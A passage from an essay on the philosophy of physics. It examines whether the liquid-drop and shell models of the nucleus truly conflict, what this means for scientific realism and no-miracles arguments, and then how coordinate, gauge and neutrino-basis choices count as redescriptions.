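The conflict might instead seem to be between a classical model and a quantum one, since water drops are everyday objects and magic numbers come from quantum mechanics. Morrison, who made the nucleus a standard example in the philosophy of science, held that the drop model gives accurate predictions only if the nucleus is treated as a classical object.

Boge shows that this is wrong. Weizsäcker used quantum mechanics to derive the mass formula. A fully quantum version of the drop model correctly predicts collective excitations and how gradually the density falls off at the nuclear surface. *Information and statistics* (2014) describes the drop as two quantum fluids, one neutral and one charged. Even the simple formula contains quantum effects. Without the exclusion principle there would be no asymmetry term, and the formula would predict that the most stable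 nuclei are made almost entirely of neutrons, since neutrons don't repel each other electrically.

Some physicists call the simple drop model semiclassical, for example in lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Physics. But the slides classify nuclear models by whether they are semiclassical or fully quantum mechanical and, separately, by whether their nucleons move independently or collectively. All four combinations occur. For example, the Fermi gas model is semiclassical like the drop model but has independent nucleons like the shell model, while models of nuclear rotation and vibration are both quantum mechanical and collective. For Boge, the real disagreement is about whether the nucleons are largely free or tightly bound to one another.

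The liquid-drop model gives nucleons a shorter mean free path than the shell model does. Making the drop model quantum mechanical doesn't lengthen its mean free path, and treating the shell model classically doesn't shorten its own. This makes the conflict harder to dismiss than one that is only between classical and quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics reproduces many predictions of quantum mechanics under suitable conditions, so that kind of conflict might be no worse than the one between Newton's and Einstein's mechanics, and one would expect the drop model to emerge from the shell model as a limit.

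### Using both models at once

Physicists often combine the drop model and the shell model to calculate a single number. The contradiction between the models might do little harm if physicists used them only for separate questions.

Fission provided an early reason to do this. Inglis describes an experiment at Geel in Belgium, in which physicists bombarded plutonium-240 with neutrons of precisely known energies. The plutonium split almost exclusively at certain neutron energies, which came in narrow clusters. One wouldn't expect this pattern if the fission barrier had a single hump. The physicist Vilen Strutinsky and others explained the clusters by proposing a barrier with two humps and a dip between them. A nucleus in the dip has only a few widely spaced energy levels, and fission becomes likely when the neutron's energy brings the nucleus close to one of them.

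Neither model produces this barrier by itself. The drop model gives one smooth hump. In the shell model, the total energy of the occupied levels fluctuates in the right way as the nucleus stretches, because some levels rise while others fall and nucleons move to the lower ones. But on average the total keeps rising. Inglis explains that this version of the shell model has nothing corresponding to the drop's narrowing neck, so the nucleus never reaches the point where further stretching releases energy.

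Strutinsky's method takes the average trend from the drop model and only the deviations from the shell model:

E = E_drop + (E_levels − E_smooth)

Here E_levels is the sum of the energies of the occupied levels, and E_smooth is the same sum recalculated after spreading the levels out until the shells disappear. The difference in brackets is the shell correction. It is negative when a large gap lies just above the occupied levels, as in a magic nucleus, and this lower energy means stronger binding. With the coefficients used above, a shell correction of about −10 MeV would remove the drop formula's error for lead-208. Inglis calls the resulting theory of fission "an artificial mixture of the best features of both theories".

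The method remains in use, especially for tables of nuclear masses. Mohammed-Azizi and Mouloudj consider the finite-range droplet model (FRDM) the best of several mass formulas that refine the drop model. It adds shell and pairing corrections to a drop energy and allows for several kinds of deformation. Physicists also use its results as data. *Bulk and neutron-proton asymmetry coefficients of the semi-empirical mass formula* (2023), for example, fits the drop formula's coefficients to measured masses, to the FRDM's 2012 mass table, or to both.

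Shell corrections make the liquid-drop model's predictions more accurate, but not exact. *Uncertainty decomposition method and its application in the liquid drop model* (2014) reduced the drop formula's systematic error by adding a simple shell term. *Global calculations on the microscopic energies and nuclear deformations* (2015) used more detailed shell calculations, but systematic deviations remained near filled shells. For silicon-28, one version underestimated the binding energy by 3.09 MeV.

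This practice counts against the idea that the two models apply to separate phenomena, since both contribute to the predicted mass of one nucleus. It is less clear whether the practice also combines contradictory assumptions. The mass formula doesn't contain a mean free path, and physicists can fit its coefficients to data without assuming one. Boge cites a finding by Cauchois and colleagues (2018) that the drop model's coefficients change only slightly when the shell corrections are calculated differently. He concludes that the drop model's success hardly depends on how physicists conceive of the interactions inside the nucleus. If so, its success with masses may not depend on a short mean free path either. The case for a conflict is stronger for collective oscillations and for reactions in which an incoming particle shares its energy, because the explanations of these depend on how the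 nucleons behave.

### Other models, and how many there are

Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson's collective model describes rotations and vibrations of the whole nucleus. An elongated nucleus that rotates with total angular momentum J has an energy proportional to J(J + 1), so its J = 4 state should lie 20/6, or about 3.3, times as far above the ground state as its J = 2 state. Berkeley Lab presents this model as a complement to the shell model, and some physicists have worked on unified models that include both collective motion and the motion of individual nucleons. In cluster models, nucleons form small groups, often of two protons and two neutrons, which hold together somewhat like the atoms in a molecule. Carbon-12 can be described as three such groups. Extra neutrons may orbit several groups at once. Cluster models differ from the liquid-drop model, which has no such internal divisions, and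 from the simple shell model, in which each nucleon moves through the whole nucleus.

Estimates of the number of rival models vary widely, mainly because people count different things. Philosophers attribute a count of more than 30 to Morrison. Boge first counted about 15, but later accepted, for the sake of argument, that there might be only four.

A count of individual models can easily exceed 30, because adding a term or changing the shape of the well may be enough to make a new one. But many of these models aren't serious rivals. Nilsson's model with an elongated well reduces to the spherical shell model when the elongation is zero, and the mass formula with five terms is a special case of longer formulas. Boge instead counts whole classes of models, which he calls success-continua, and arrives at about 15.

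The lower figure comes from a textbook by the physicists David Rowe and John Wood, who say that most developments in nuclear physics rest on four models: the collective model (which Boge equates with the liquid drop), the shell model, pair-coupling models and mean-field models. Pair-coupling models build the nucleus from pairs of nucleons, and mean-field models calculate the average potential from the forces between nucleons instead of assuming its shape. Other philosophers also count four families, but they list the drop, shell, cluster and quark models.

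Two models can both be foundational without contradicting each other, however. A mean-field calculation can supply the potential in which the shell model's nucleons move, which makes the two closely related. Boge therefore allows for between two and four incompatible classes. The drop and shell models are the pair whose incompatibility he argues for in detail, and the precedent from nuclear physics depends mostly on them.

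## Whether the nuclear conflict is real, and what follows for realism

The liquid-drop and shell models seem to disagree about how often nucleons collide, yet physicists use both. This makes them a promising example for the first premise of the argument from precedent, that science rightly keeps inconsistent models. But if physicists can explain both models' successes without a contradiction, the nuclear case is like that of light, whose wave and particle pictures stopped conflicting once physicists had a better theory.

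### Why nucleons rarely collide

One would not expect nucleons to move independently, given the force between them. Stroberg (2026), in *What we talk about when we talk about nuclear structure*, compares this force with the one between two neon atoms. The two look alike when their scales are suitably adjusted. Both are negligible at long distances, attractive at medium ones and strongly repulsive close up. Free nucleons deflect each other so readily that a nucleon should travel only about a femtometre through a nucleus before it collides.

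The physicist Victor Weisskopf argued in the early 1950s that the exclusion principle prevents most of these collisions. A collision must move both nucleons into empty states. In a nucleus at its lowest energy, nucleons fill all the states up to some highest energy E_F, so any two have a combined energy of at most 2E_F. The empty states are all above E_F, so the two nucleons would need more than 2E_F to occupy them. Energy conservation therefore rules the collision out, however strong the force is. Real nuclei follow this picture only approximately, because the force also mixes in some states above E_F.

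A nucleon that enters from outside has energy above the Fermi energy, E_F, so some collisions become possible. Close to E_F, doubling this excess energy makes them about four times as frequent, because the nucleon can hit partners from a range of energies twice as wide, and the two can then share the energy in about twice as many ways.

The table below gives rough figures for a nucleus in which E_F lies 37 MeV above the bottom of the well. The figures are based on the assumptions that nucleons scatter equally in all directions and that, without the exclusion principle, the mean free path would be 1 femtometre at every energy.

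| Energy above E_F (MeV) | Collisions that remain possible | Mean free path (femtometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | unlimited |
| 8 | 3% | 36 |
| 20 | 13% | 8 |
| 50 | 40% | 2.5 |

The real values differ, because free nucleons deflect each other less readily at high energies. But the mean free path clearly varies between nucleons in the same nucleus. It can be much longer than the nucleus's width for nucleons in the lowest orbits, and shorter than that width for a fast nucleon entering from outside.

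This only partly supports Niels Bohr's picture, in which an incoming particle shares its energy almost at once. A slow neutron that enters a heavy nucleus ends up only about 5 to 8 MeV above E_F, where collisions are still rare. Bohr was therefore wrong to assume a short mean free path for the slow neutrons that cause fission in uranium-235.

His conclusion holds without a short mean free path. A slow neutron speeds up enormously as it falls into the well, and quantum mechanics implies that such an abrupt change of speed reflects most of a particle's wave, whether the particle is entering or leaving. A neutron that arrives with an energy of 1 electronvolt has only about a one in a thousand chance of escaping each time it reaches the surface from inside, so it would cross the nucleus about a thousand times before getting out. It therefore almost certainly collides first, even if its mean free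 path is several times the width of the nucleus. After that, it shares its energy with other nucleons, and it takes a long time for any one of them to gain enough to leave. The prediction requires only a collision before escape, which is a weaker assumption than a short mean free path and is compatible with the shell model.

### How independent nucleons move together

Boge's other reason for giving the drop model a short mean free path is that the model predicts collective oscillations. In an ordinary fluid, molecules move together because they constantly collide. Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson's collective model, from the 1950s, explains how nucleons can move together without constantly colliding.

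Nucleons outside a filled shell can have elongated orbits, which slightly stretch the potential well that all the nucleons share. The stretched well changes the orbits of the other nucleons, which stretch it further. The nucleus can settle into an elongated shape this way, and it can rotate or vibrate as a whole while its nucleons hardly ever collide.

Liquid helium-3 shows that such behaviour isn't peculiar to nuclei. Its atoms also obey the exclusion principle, and near absolute zero they have a very long mean free path, but it is still a liquid, with a surface and a nearly constant density. It also carries a kind of sound in which the atoms respond to a shared field instead of colliding with their neighbours.

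Measured moments of inertia are also direct evidence against treating the nucleus as an ordinary fluid. If an elongated drop of frictionless fluid rotated, mainly its bulges would travel around the surface, and little of the fluid would go around with them. The drop would therefore have a small moment of inertia and widely spaced rotational energies. The measured moments of inertia of nuclei are several times larger, though smaller than those of a rigid body. Calculations with independent nucleons that form pairs give values in the right range.

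Boge accepts that averaging over the details of the shell model could, in principle, reproduce successful drop models. He still considers the two models strictly incompatible, because changing the shell model's mean free path to the drop model's value yields no known drop model and ruins the shell model's predictions. But changing the mean free path is only one route from one model to the other. Bohr and Mottelson's explanation keeps the mean free path long and derives the collective motion from changes in the shared well. The quantum version of the drop model describes the motion of the surface and leaves out the orbits of individual nucleons without denying that they exist.

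### Rotation from nuclear forces

Bohr and Mottelson assumed much of what a complete theory would have to derive, including the shape of the well. In first-principles calculations, physicists try to start from the forces between nucleons. In *Ab Initio Emergence and Collapse of Nuclear Collectivity near N=Z=40*, Cao, Jiao and Hu (2026) studied molybdenum-86 and five nuclei with equal numbers of protons and neutrons, from krypton-72 to ruthenium-88. Some nuclei in this region rotate collectively and others hardly do, although they differ by only a few nucleons.

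The forces come from chiral effective field theory, which approximates the physics of quarks at low energies. They act between pairs and triples of nucleons and weren't adjusted to nuclei of this size. Cao and colleagues first transformed the equations to separate a core of 28 protons and 28 neutrons from the nucleons outside it, which could occupy any orbit between the magic numbers 28 and 82. The remaining problem was still too large to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution. They constructed states with many different shapes, converted each into states with definite angular momentum and numbers of protons and neutrons, and calculated how these states mix.

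For zirconium-80, three shapes at first had almost the same energy: a sphere, an elongated shape, and one with three unequal axes. After the conversion the elongated shape had the lowest energy. The calculation reproduced the observed rotational states, and its ground-state energy was within 0.6% of the measured value. Across all six nuclei, binding energies were within 0.8%.

A stricter test is how strongly a nucleus emits gamma rays as it drops from its first rotational state to its ground state. Stroberg explains that physicists compare such transitions with Weisskopf's estimate for a single nucleon. For this type of transition the estimate is

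B = (1.2⁴/4π) × (3/5)² × A^(4/3)

in units of e² fm⁴, where e is the proton's charge. A value far above the estimate indicates that many nucleons contribute together. For zirconium-80 the formula gives about 20.

| | Strength (e² fm⁴) | Multiple of the single-nucleon estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1,910 ± 180 | 93 |
| Calculated | 2,137 | 104 |
| Calculated without one type of orbit | 13.8 | 0.7 |

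The last row comes from an experiment in which Cao and colleagues repeated the calculation but kept protons and neutrons out of one orbit, labelled 2d5/2. The ground state became nearly spherical and the collective transition disappeared. In the full calculation, this orbit lies unusually close in energy to the one below it in strontium-76 and zirconium-80. Nucleons spread over both orbits and together stretch the nucleus. The two orbits are further apart in molybdenum-86 and ruthenium-88, where the collective behaviour fades. The experiment shows that collective rotation in this calculation depends on details of the shell structure, but it doesn't isolate a single cause, since emptying an orbit removes every effect that involves it. The energy gap at 40 nucleons stays open throughout, so the nuclei can rotate without losing their shells.

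The calculation underestimates the transition strength in strontium-76, and Cao and colleagues can't tell whether the error comes from the forces or from their approximations. Their numerical checks don't cover uncertainty in the forces. Earlier first-principles calculations also reached this region with a different method, but obtaining the rotational energies and the transition strengths together was difficult. All six nuclei are much lighter than uranium. The calculation describes rotation, so it doesn't show how a nucleus splits, and it also doesn't test the cluster models.

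In their 2010 textbook, Rowe and Wood were hopeful but cautious about unification. They thought a unified view was within reach and that physicists were moving from "the end of the beginning" to "the beginning of the middle", a period they expected to last for decades. They left the details to a second volume. Some ten years later, Boge noted that it still hadn't appeared and called the hope for unification faint. That judgment now looks too pessimistic for collective rotation, where one set of forces yields both the nucleons' orbits and the motion of the whole nucleus. For fission, it is still reasonable to wait before judging the prospects of unification.

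The conflict between the two models is weaker than Boge claims. The mass formula, collective oscillations and the capture of slow neutrons don't require a short mean free path. Nobody has derived every success of the drop model from the shell model, but that doesn't show that the two models contradict each other.

### The problem of inconsistent models

Philosophers have mostly treated the conflict between the two nuclear models as real, and asked whether someone who accepts both can still be a scientific realist. Perspectivism, which Ronald Giere developed for science in 2006, is one attempt to show that they can. According to Giere, a model represents a real system, but always selectively and from a particular point of view, much as human vision registers only some wavelengths of light.

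Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, reconstructs the argument that this combination fails. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Successful scientific models are approximately true.
2. A model is true if it represents its target accurately, at least in part.
3. An accurate representation matches features of the model one to one with states of affairs in the target.
4. These states of affairs consist of things with essential properties, and they are what makes the model's claims true.
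5. Different models accurately represent the same target in different ways, each from the perspective of its own theory.
6. So the target has several sets of essential properties, which may be inconsistent with each other.

Nothing can have inconsistent properties. In Massimi's example, a nucleus can't be essentially a drop of incompressible fluid and also essentially a bunch of strongly interacting quarks. We must therefore reject at least one premise. The first premise expresses realism and the fifth expresses perspectivism, so the argument seems to force a choice between them.

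Morrison gives up realism about the nuclear models. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her conclusion that, in this case, "perspectivism is simply a re-branded version of instrumentalism", the view that models are useful for making predictions but don't describe what the world is like. She reasons that the nucleus has some definite structure, while each model accounts for only certain kinds of evidence, has internal problems and provides little theoretical understanding, so the success of such a model is no reason to believe it. The encyclopedia replies that Giere would probably reject her premise that the nucleus has a definite structure, since he doesn't think we can understand a phenomenon independently of every model. But rejecting that premise means giving up much of what makes a view realist.

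Morrison's argument has weakened for other reasons. Part of it rested on the mistaken belief that the drop model must treat the nucleus as a classical object. Her complaint about theoretical understanding also has less force now that physicists can trace collective rotation to particular orbits.

Chakravartty keeps realism and denies that the properties conflict. He takes the models to describe dispositions, like the solubility of salt, that appear in different circumstances. The philosopher Alexander Rueger similarly proposes that the models describe relations between the system and its conditions instead of intrinsic properties. Nuclear experiments provide some support for this. Stroberg describes reactions that end before the other nucleons can respond, as when a fast electron knocks out a single proton. These reactions show how individual nucleons behave, while a strong gamma transition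 shows how many of them move together. The mean free path also depends on circumstances, since it changes with a nucleon's energy.

Appealing to dispositions helps less with shell corrections, which combine the two models to predict one mass. The models supply different parts of the energy of a nucleus in a single condition, its ground state, so they can't be describing how it behaves under different conditions.

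### Possibilities and processes

Massimi rejects the third and fourth premises. She objects to the third by pointing out that her son's Meccano model of the Forth Bridge and a picture of the bridge on a stamp both correspond to the real bridge, but neither is a scientific model. She objects to the fourth by considering the old claim that burning metals release phlogiston. No actual state of affairs ever made this claim true. If fictional states of affairs were enough, phlogiston theory would pass the realist's test as easily as modern chemistry does.

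She proposes that many models represent possibilities. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists use models of particles that may not exist to work out what to look for and what they can exclude. These models can contradict each other without being defective, because incompatible things can each be possible. Physicists would still make progress if they ruled out all of them.

But the bridge example doesn't refute the third premise. It shows that correspondence isn't enough to make something a scientific model, whereas the premise says an accurate model needs correspondence. One of Massimi's referees raised a related objection, that two models can make contradictory claims about a target whether or not they represent it by correspondence. She answers that the contradiction is a problem only if we read both models as accurate descriptions of the target's real properties. She adds that we can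 avoid the problem by reading them as useful fictions, but then we are no longer realists.

Her account also fits hypothetical particles better than it fits nuclei. Physicists who calculate the mass of lead-208 want the actual mass of a nucleus that certainly exists. Massimi later extended her view to nuclear models in the book *Perspectival Realism*, where she holds that comparing many perspectives lets scientists identify stable phenomena that don't depend on any of them. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that her view is realist only about the things it treats as independent of perspective. The objection suggests that perspectives contribute little to the realism, though she could still be right about those things.

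In *Models of the Nucleus*, William Penn grants that the models contradict each other about things, such as what nucleons are like and how they make up the nucleus, but argues that they agree about processes. In any experiment on a nucleus, researchers do something to it and then record a signal, and what happens in between is part of the experiment. Penn concludes that experiments directly support claims about these processes, while claims about things need further premises that experiments can't supply.

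One difficulty for Penn's view is that colliding is itself a process. If the drop model required frequent collisions and the shell model required rare ones, the models would conflict over what Penn says they share. His view therefore depends on the physics of the exclusion principle. Given that physics, the oscillation of the whole nucleus and the excitation of a single nucleon are processes that can both occur in the same nucleus.

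### How often false theories succeed

Boge uses the case of the nucleus to argue against realism in general. Realists often defend their view with the no-miracles argument, according to which the success of science would be a miracle if successful theories weren't at least approximately true. The argument works only if false theories rarely pass serious tests. Boge asks how often false theories must pass such tests in a field with several incompatible but successful kinds of theory.

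Let the field have k classes of successful theories, where theories from different classes are strictly incompatible. At most one class can contain approximately true theories. Without a reason to favour any class, Boge concludes that the probability that a given theory is approximately true is at most 1/k. He then defines

- g as the probability that an approximately true theory passes its tests,
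- f as the probability that a false theory does, and
- e as the probability that a theory from the field passes, whether it is true or false.

If the probability of truth is exactly 1/k, the most favourable value for realists, then

e = g/k + f(k − 1)/k

and therefore

f = (ke − g)/(k − 1)

Suppose true theories always pass (g = 1) and 80% of all theories in the field do (e = 0.8). With two classes, half of all theories are true, and these account for 50 of the 80 percentage points. The other 30 must come from the false half, so 60% of false theories pass. With four classes, the figure rises to 73%.

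| Expected success e | f for k = 2 | f for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Boge thinks that nuclear physics has between two and four such classes and a high rate of success. If so, passing a test is poor evidence of truth. He argues in *An argument against global no miracles arguments* that believing only the posits that a theory's success depends on does not solve this problem, because in the nuclear case those are the posits that conflict. But Weisskopf's argument shows that the strong forces of the drop model and the rare collisions of the shell model are compatible.

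In *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, Nyström (2025) examines an earlier version of Boge's argument, directed at the philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann. They estimate a new theory's chance of success from the past success rate in its field. If 80% of theories succeed and only 10% of false ones do, at least 78% must be approximately true, because false theories succeed too rarely to account for the remaining successes. This contradicts the limit of 50% for two incompatible classes. Nyström accepts the mathematics but denies that it discredits the estimate, because one can keep the 80% and conclude that false theories succeed more often than realists thought. Boge draws the same conclusion in his later version, so the two mainly disagree about what the argument refutes. Nyström doesn't settle whether many fields contain many incompatible classes.

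Boge considers the objection that expected unification could justify a probability above 1/k. If t is the probability that a theory is approximately true, the general formula is

f = (e − gt)/(1 − t)

With g = 1 and e = 0.8, f falls below 0.5 only if t is above 0.6, and falls to 0.1 only if t reaches 0.78. Boge grants that good prospects for unification could justify such an increase, and in his numerical examples he assumes that the only serious candidate is some future shell model. He considers a probability of 0.8 overconfident. Cao and colleagues' calculation is the kind of evidence that should raise the probability, because it obtains collective rotation from nucleons in shell-model orbits, but one calculation for six nuclei can't justify a precise figure.

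Another problem is that the formula treats success as all or nothing. The drop model predicts masses well but doesn't predict nuclear spins, so it isn't clear whether it counts as successful or what value e should have. The argument also needs at least two classes. If the drop and shell models belong to one class, and no other pair of nuclear models is strictly incompatible, then k is 1 and the formula no longer applies. Boge argues in detail for incompatibility only in this pair, so his conclusion about nuclear physics is no more secure than the claim that the two models conflict over the mean free path.

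### What to keep the models for

Both models would be worth keeping as tools for calculation even if neither were true. Zirconium-80 has a binding energy of about 670 MeV, so an error of 0.6% is 4 MeV, while the drop formula's typical error is about 3 MeV, and anyone can evaluate it on a pocket calculator. Better knowledge of nuclear forces hasn't made the formula obsolete, and may never make it obsolete for someone who needs thousands of masses quickly. But usefulness alone is weak support for pluralism, since people also keep approximations that everyone agrees are false.

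Realists can defend the models more strongly by treating them as partly true. The philosopher Juha Saatsi, whose view Massimi and McCoy summarise in *Understanding Perspectivism* (2020), holds that explanations containing idealizations can still give real understanding because they correctly answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The drop model correctly implies that a nucleus with more protons would release more energy by splitting, because of the electric repulsion between protons. This answer doesn't depend on how often nucleons collide. The shell model correctly implies that adding a neutron to a filled shell changes the spin of the nucleus, and this answer does depend on nucleons having their own orbits. A realist can believe both answers without believing that the nucleus is literally an ordinary fluid.

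The remaining option is to keep both models only until physicists unify them. This describes the research well, but models can stay in use after unification. Engineers still design lenses with the wave theory of light, even though quantum electrodynamics has long since explained why it works. Unification changes the justification for using a model, because physicists can then derive where it will fail instead of finding out by trial and error.

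The nuclear case therefore supports the first premise of the argument from precedent only in a weak form. Physicists rightly keep two models whose assumptions conflict if taken literally, but they can increasingly explain why both succeed in terms of the same nucleons and forces. They can use both models without accepting that the nucleus has no single correct description, and many are trying to find such a description.

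## Coordinates and gauge in physics

Descriptions that differ only in coordinates or gauge don't conflict. They use different numbers for the same situation, and a calculation is enough to show that they agree. The liquid-drop and shell models, by contrast, at least appear to conflict, and physicists had to learn a good deal about nuclei before they could explain why both succeed.

Take an arrow that ends 3 units east and 4 units north of where it starts. In axes that point east and north, its coordinates are (3, 4). If the axes turn anticlockwise by about 53°, so that the first one lies along the arrow, the coordinates become (5, 0). An exact rule converts the old coordinates (x, y) into the new ones:

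x' = 0.6x + 0.8y

y' = −0.8x + 0.6y

Another rule converts them back:

x = 0.6x' − 0.8y'

y = 0.8x' + 0.6y'

The arrow's length is an invariant, a quantity that stays the same under every permitted change of description. By Pythagoras's theorem it is √(3² + 4²) = 5 in the first pair of axes and √(5² + 0²) = 5 in the second. Angles between arrows are also invariants. A second arrow has coordinates (4, 3) in the first pair of axes and (4.8, −1.4) in the second, and in both it lies about 16° clockwise from the first arrow.

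The number of zeros among an arrow's coordinates depends on both the arrow and the axes, so it is not an invariant. The first arrow has two non-zero coordinates in the original axes and one in the turned axes.

Which quantities are invariant depends on which coordinate changes we allow. If we measure distances east in half-units but leave the other axis alone, the first arrow becomes (6, 4), and the same formula for length gives 7.2 instead of 5.

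### Changing the potentials

Gauge freedom is the freedom to change a description without changing anything it describes. Voltage, or electric potential, is an early example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) recounts an experiment by Michael Faraday with a hollow metal vessel. Charging the vessel raises the electric potential of everything inside it but has no physical effect on the contents. James Clerk Maxwell concluded that there was no reason to think the potential denotes a physical state.

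Electromagnetism uses a scalar potential Φ, which is a number at each point, and a vector potential A, which is an arrow at each point. The electric field E and the magnetic field B follow from them:

E = −∇Φ − (1/c) ∂A/∂t

B = ∇ × A

Here c is the speed of light. The gradient ∇Φ is an arrow that points in the direction in which Φ rises fastest, and the curl ∇ × A measures how A circulates around a point. Jackson (2002), in *From Lorenz to Coulomb and other explicit gauge transformations*, works through several ways of changing the potentials without changing the fields. One picks any smooth function χ of position and time and replaces the potentials with

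A' = A + ∇χ

Φ' = Φ − (1/c) ∂χ/∂t

The magnetic field stays the same because a gradient has no curl, just as a path that loops back to its start cannot go uphill the whole way. The electric field doesn't change either, because the effects of the changes in A and Φ on it cancel.

For example, the potentials (0, 2x, 0) and (−2y, 0, 0) both give a uniform magnetic field of strength 2 along the third axis. At the point x = 3, y = 1, the first potential is 6 units long and points along the second axis, while the second is 2 units long and points backwards along the first axis. The two potentials differ by the gradient of χ = −2xy.

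### The Coulomb and Lorenz gauges

Physicists usually fix a gauge by imposing a condition on the potentials. Two common conditions are

Coulomb gauge: ∇ · A = 0

Lorenz gauge: ∇ · A + (1/c) ∂Φ/∂t = 0

where the divergence ∇ · A measures how much A spreads out from a point. The scalar potentials are then

Coulomb gauge: Φ(x, t) = ∫ ρ(x', t)/R d³x'

Lorenz gauge: Φ(x, t) = ∫ ρ(x', t − R/c)/R d³x'

where ρ is the density of electric charge and R is the distance between x and x'. The only difference is the time at which one evaluates the charge density. Suppose a charge on the Sun moves. In the Coulomb gauge, the scalar potential on Earth changes at once, while in the Lorenz gauge it changes about eight minutes later, when light from the Sun would arrive.

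The Coulomb gauge might therefore seem to involve an influence that travels faster than light. But its vector potential also changes at once, in just the way needed to keep the fields on Earth the same until the eight minutes are up. Jackson gives the function that converts the Lorenz potentials into the Coulomb ones:

χ = −c ∫ (1/R) ∫₀^(R/c) ρ(x', t − τ) dτ d³x'

One can add any constant to χ, since only its derivatives matter. Jackson also describes a family of gauges that differ in the speed at which the scalar potential spreads, which can be chosen freely. The Lorenz gauge is the member with speed c, and the Coulomb gauge is the limit of infinite speed. The fields travel at the speed of light in all of these gauges.

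*Gauge Invariance through Gauge Fixing* (Wallace, 2024) compares choosing a gauge to choosing coordinates and describes the choice as a matter of convenience. The Coulomb gauge shows clearly which properties of the electromagnetic field can vary independently. But it requires separating space from time in a particular way, so the Lorenz gauge is easier to use for calculations in relativity.

### A test for redescription

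Two descriptions are redescriptions of each other if they meet three conditions:

1. An exact rule translates each into the other without loss.
2. They agree on every invariant.
3. No experiment can tell them apart.

Two descriptions can be exactly translatable into each other without meaning the same thing. If a faulty thermometer always reads 10°C too low, adding 10 to its readings gives the correct temperatures, but the original readings are still false as Celsius readings. Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2017), in *Why surplus structure is not superfluous*, similarly hold that formal equivalence doesn't make two theories the same, since the theories must at least also represent the same empirical data.

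The two pairs of axes pass the test, and so do the Coulomb and Lorenz gauges. The liquid-drop and shell models fail it because a drop's shape and volume don't determine the spins that the shell model predicts.

Wallace calls a description gauge-invariant if it is the same for any two sets of potentials that differ only by a gauge transformation, and complete if it differs for any two sets that differ in any other way. For a pair of arrows, the two lengths are invariant under rotation but incomplete, because pairs with the same lengths can form different angles. Adding the angle from one arrow to the other makes the description complete.

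Wallace points out that fixing a gauge also gives an invariant and complete description. For example, if everyone turns their axes until the first axis lies along the first arrow, they all get (5, 0) and (4.8, −1.4), whichever axes they started with. These numbers describe the length of the first arrow and the position of the second relative to it.

In the same way, the vector potential's value in the Coulomb gauge is a physical fact. But it isn't a fact about the point to which the formula assigns it, because it depends on the magnetic field throughout space. Wallace thinks the proper objection to most descriptions that fix a gauge is this nonlocality, not their dependence on gauge.

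Physicists may not know every invariant, so it can be hard to tell whether two descriptions agree on all of them. In the late nineteenth century, Oliver Heaviside and Heinrich Hertz rewrote Maxwell's theory in terms of fields alone, and the potentials seemed to add nothing. In 1959, Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm considered an experiment in which electrons pass on either side of a long, shielded coil. A current in the coil produces a magnetic field inside it but none outside, where the electrons travel. According to quantum mechanics, the current should still shift the pattern of bright and dark bands that the electrons form on a screen.

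The shift depends on the total of the vector potential around a closed loop that encloses the coil:

∮ A · dx

This total equals the magnetic flux through the coil. A gauge transformation doesn't change it, because the gradient of χ adds up to zero around a closed loop. Experiments from 1960 onwards appear to confirm the prediction. Potentials that give the same fields everywhere outside the coil can therefore differ in a way that an experiment detects.

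### The two bases of the neutrino

Unlike the arrow, some things that physicists describe with vectors have preferred axes. Neutrinos are particles that come in three flavours: electron, muon and tau. *Recent Developments in Neutrino Phenomenology* defines each flavour by the charged particle paired with the neutrino in weak interactions, the processes by which neutrinos are produced and detected. Neutrinos also have three states with definite masses, ν₁, ν₂ and ν₃. Each flavour is a combination of the mass states, and vice versa.

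A simplified case with two flavours shows how this works. Let

ν_e = 0.8ν₁ + 0.6ν₂

ν_μ = −0.6ν₁ + 0.8ν₂

In quantum mechanics, the probability of finding a neutrino in one of these states is the square of that state's coefficient. An electron neutrino therefore has a 64% probability of being in ν₁ and a 36% probability of being in ν₂.

*The current status of neutrino mixing* (2011) explains that the relative phase of the mass states changes as the neutrino travels. When they are half a cycle apart, the state that started as ν_e has become 0.8ν₁ − 0.6ν₂. Its coefficients are 0.8² − 0.6² = 0.28 for ν_e and −0.96 for ν_μ. A detector would find a muon neutrino with 92% probability, although the probabilities of the two mass states haven't changed. After a full cycle, the neutrino is an electron neutrino again.

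In general, the probability that the flavour changes is

P = sin²(2θ) sin²(Δm²L/4E)

in units where ħ and c equal one. Here θ is the angle between the two bases (37° in the example), Δm² is the difference between the squared masses, L is the distance travelled and E is the energy.

Physicists can do the whole calculation in either basis. The equations for how a neutrino travels are more complicated in the flavour basis because the flavours continually mix, but the predictions are the same. The two bases therefore pass the test for redescription. Neither requires a neutrino to have a definite flavour and a definite mass at the same time, which would be a contradiction.

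Still, neither basis is arbitrary. Rotating the mass basis by another 10° would give states that neither have definite masses nor match the flavours that detectors register. The mass basis is special only because the masses differ. If ν₁ and ν₂ had equal masses, every combination of them would have that mass too, and the way they travel would not distinguish any one pair of states. *Classical Reconstruction of the PMNS Matrix Using a Mechanical Neutrino Oscillator* (2025) accordingly lists distinct masses among the conditions for a change of flavour.

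The angle between the bases is an invariant that physicists can measure. The oscillations of real neutrinos depend on three such angles and a phase, which appear in a table of coefficients called the PMNS matrix. So although physicists are free to choose a basis, there are objective facts about which bases matter for particular processes and how those bases are related.

### Are gauge variables surplus?

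Philosophers disagree about what the potentials represent, if anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three interpretations. The potentials may describe a significant feature of the world. They may be surplus, meaning content that the theory doesn't need. Or they may be scaffolding, which helps physicists write the theory down but, like the choice of letters for variables, isn't part of its content.

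*Understanding Gauge* (Weatherall 2015) defines precisely how potentials can be excess structure. If experiments can reveal only electromagnetic fields, then a potential that is zero everywhere and one that equals the gradient of some function represent the same situation, one with no fields. But a formulation based on potentials treats them as different. According to Weatherall, a formulation probably has excess structure if it contains models that we interpret as having the same content but that aren't mathematically equivalent. Counting (3, 4) and (5, 0) as two arrows, when they describe one arrow in two pairs of axes, would be the same kind of unnecessary distinction.

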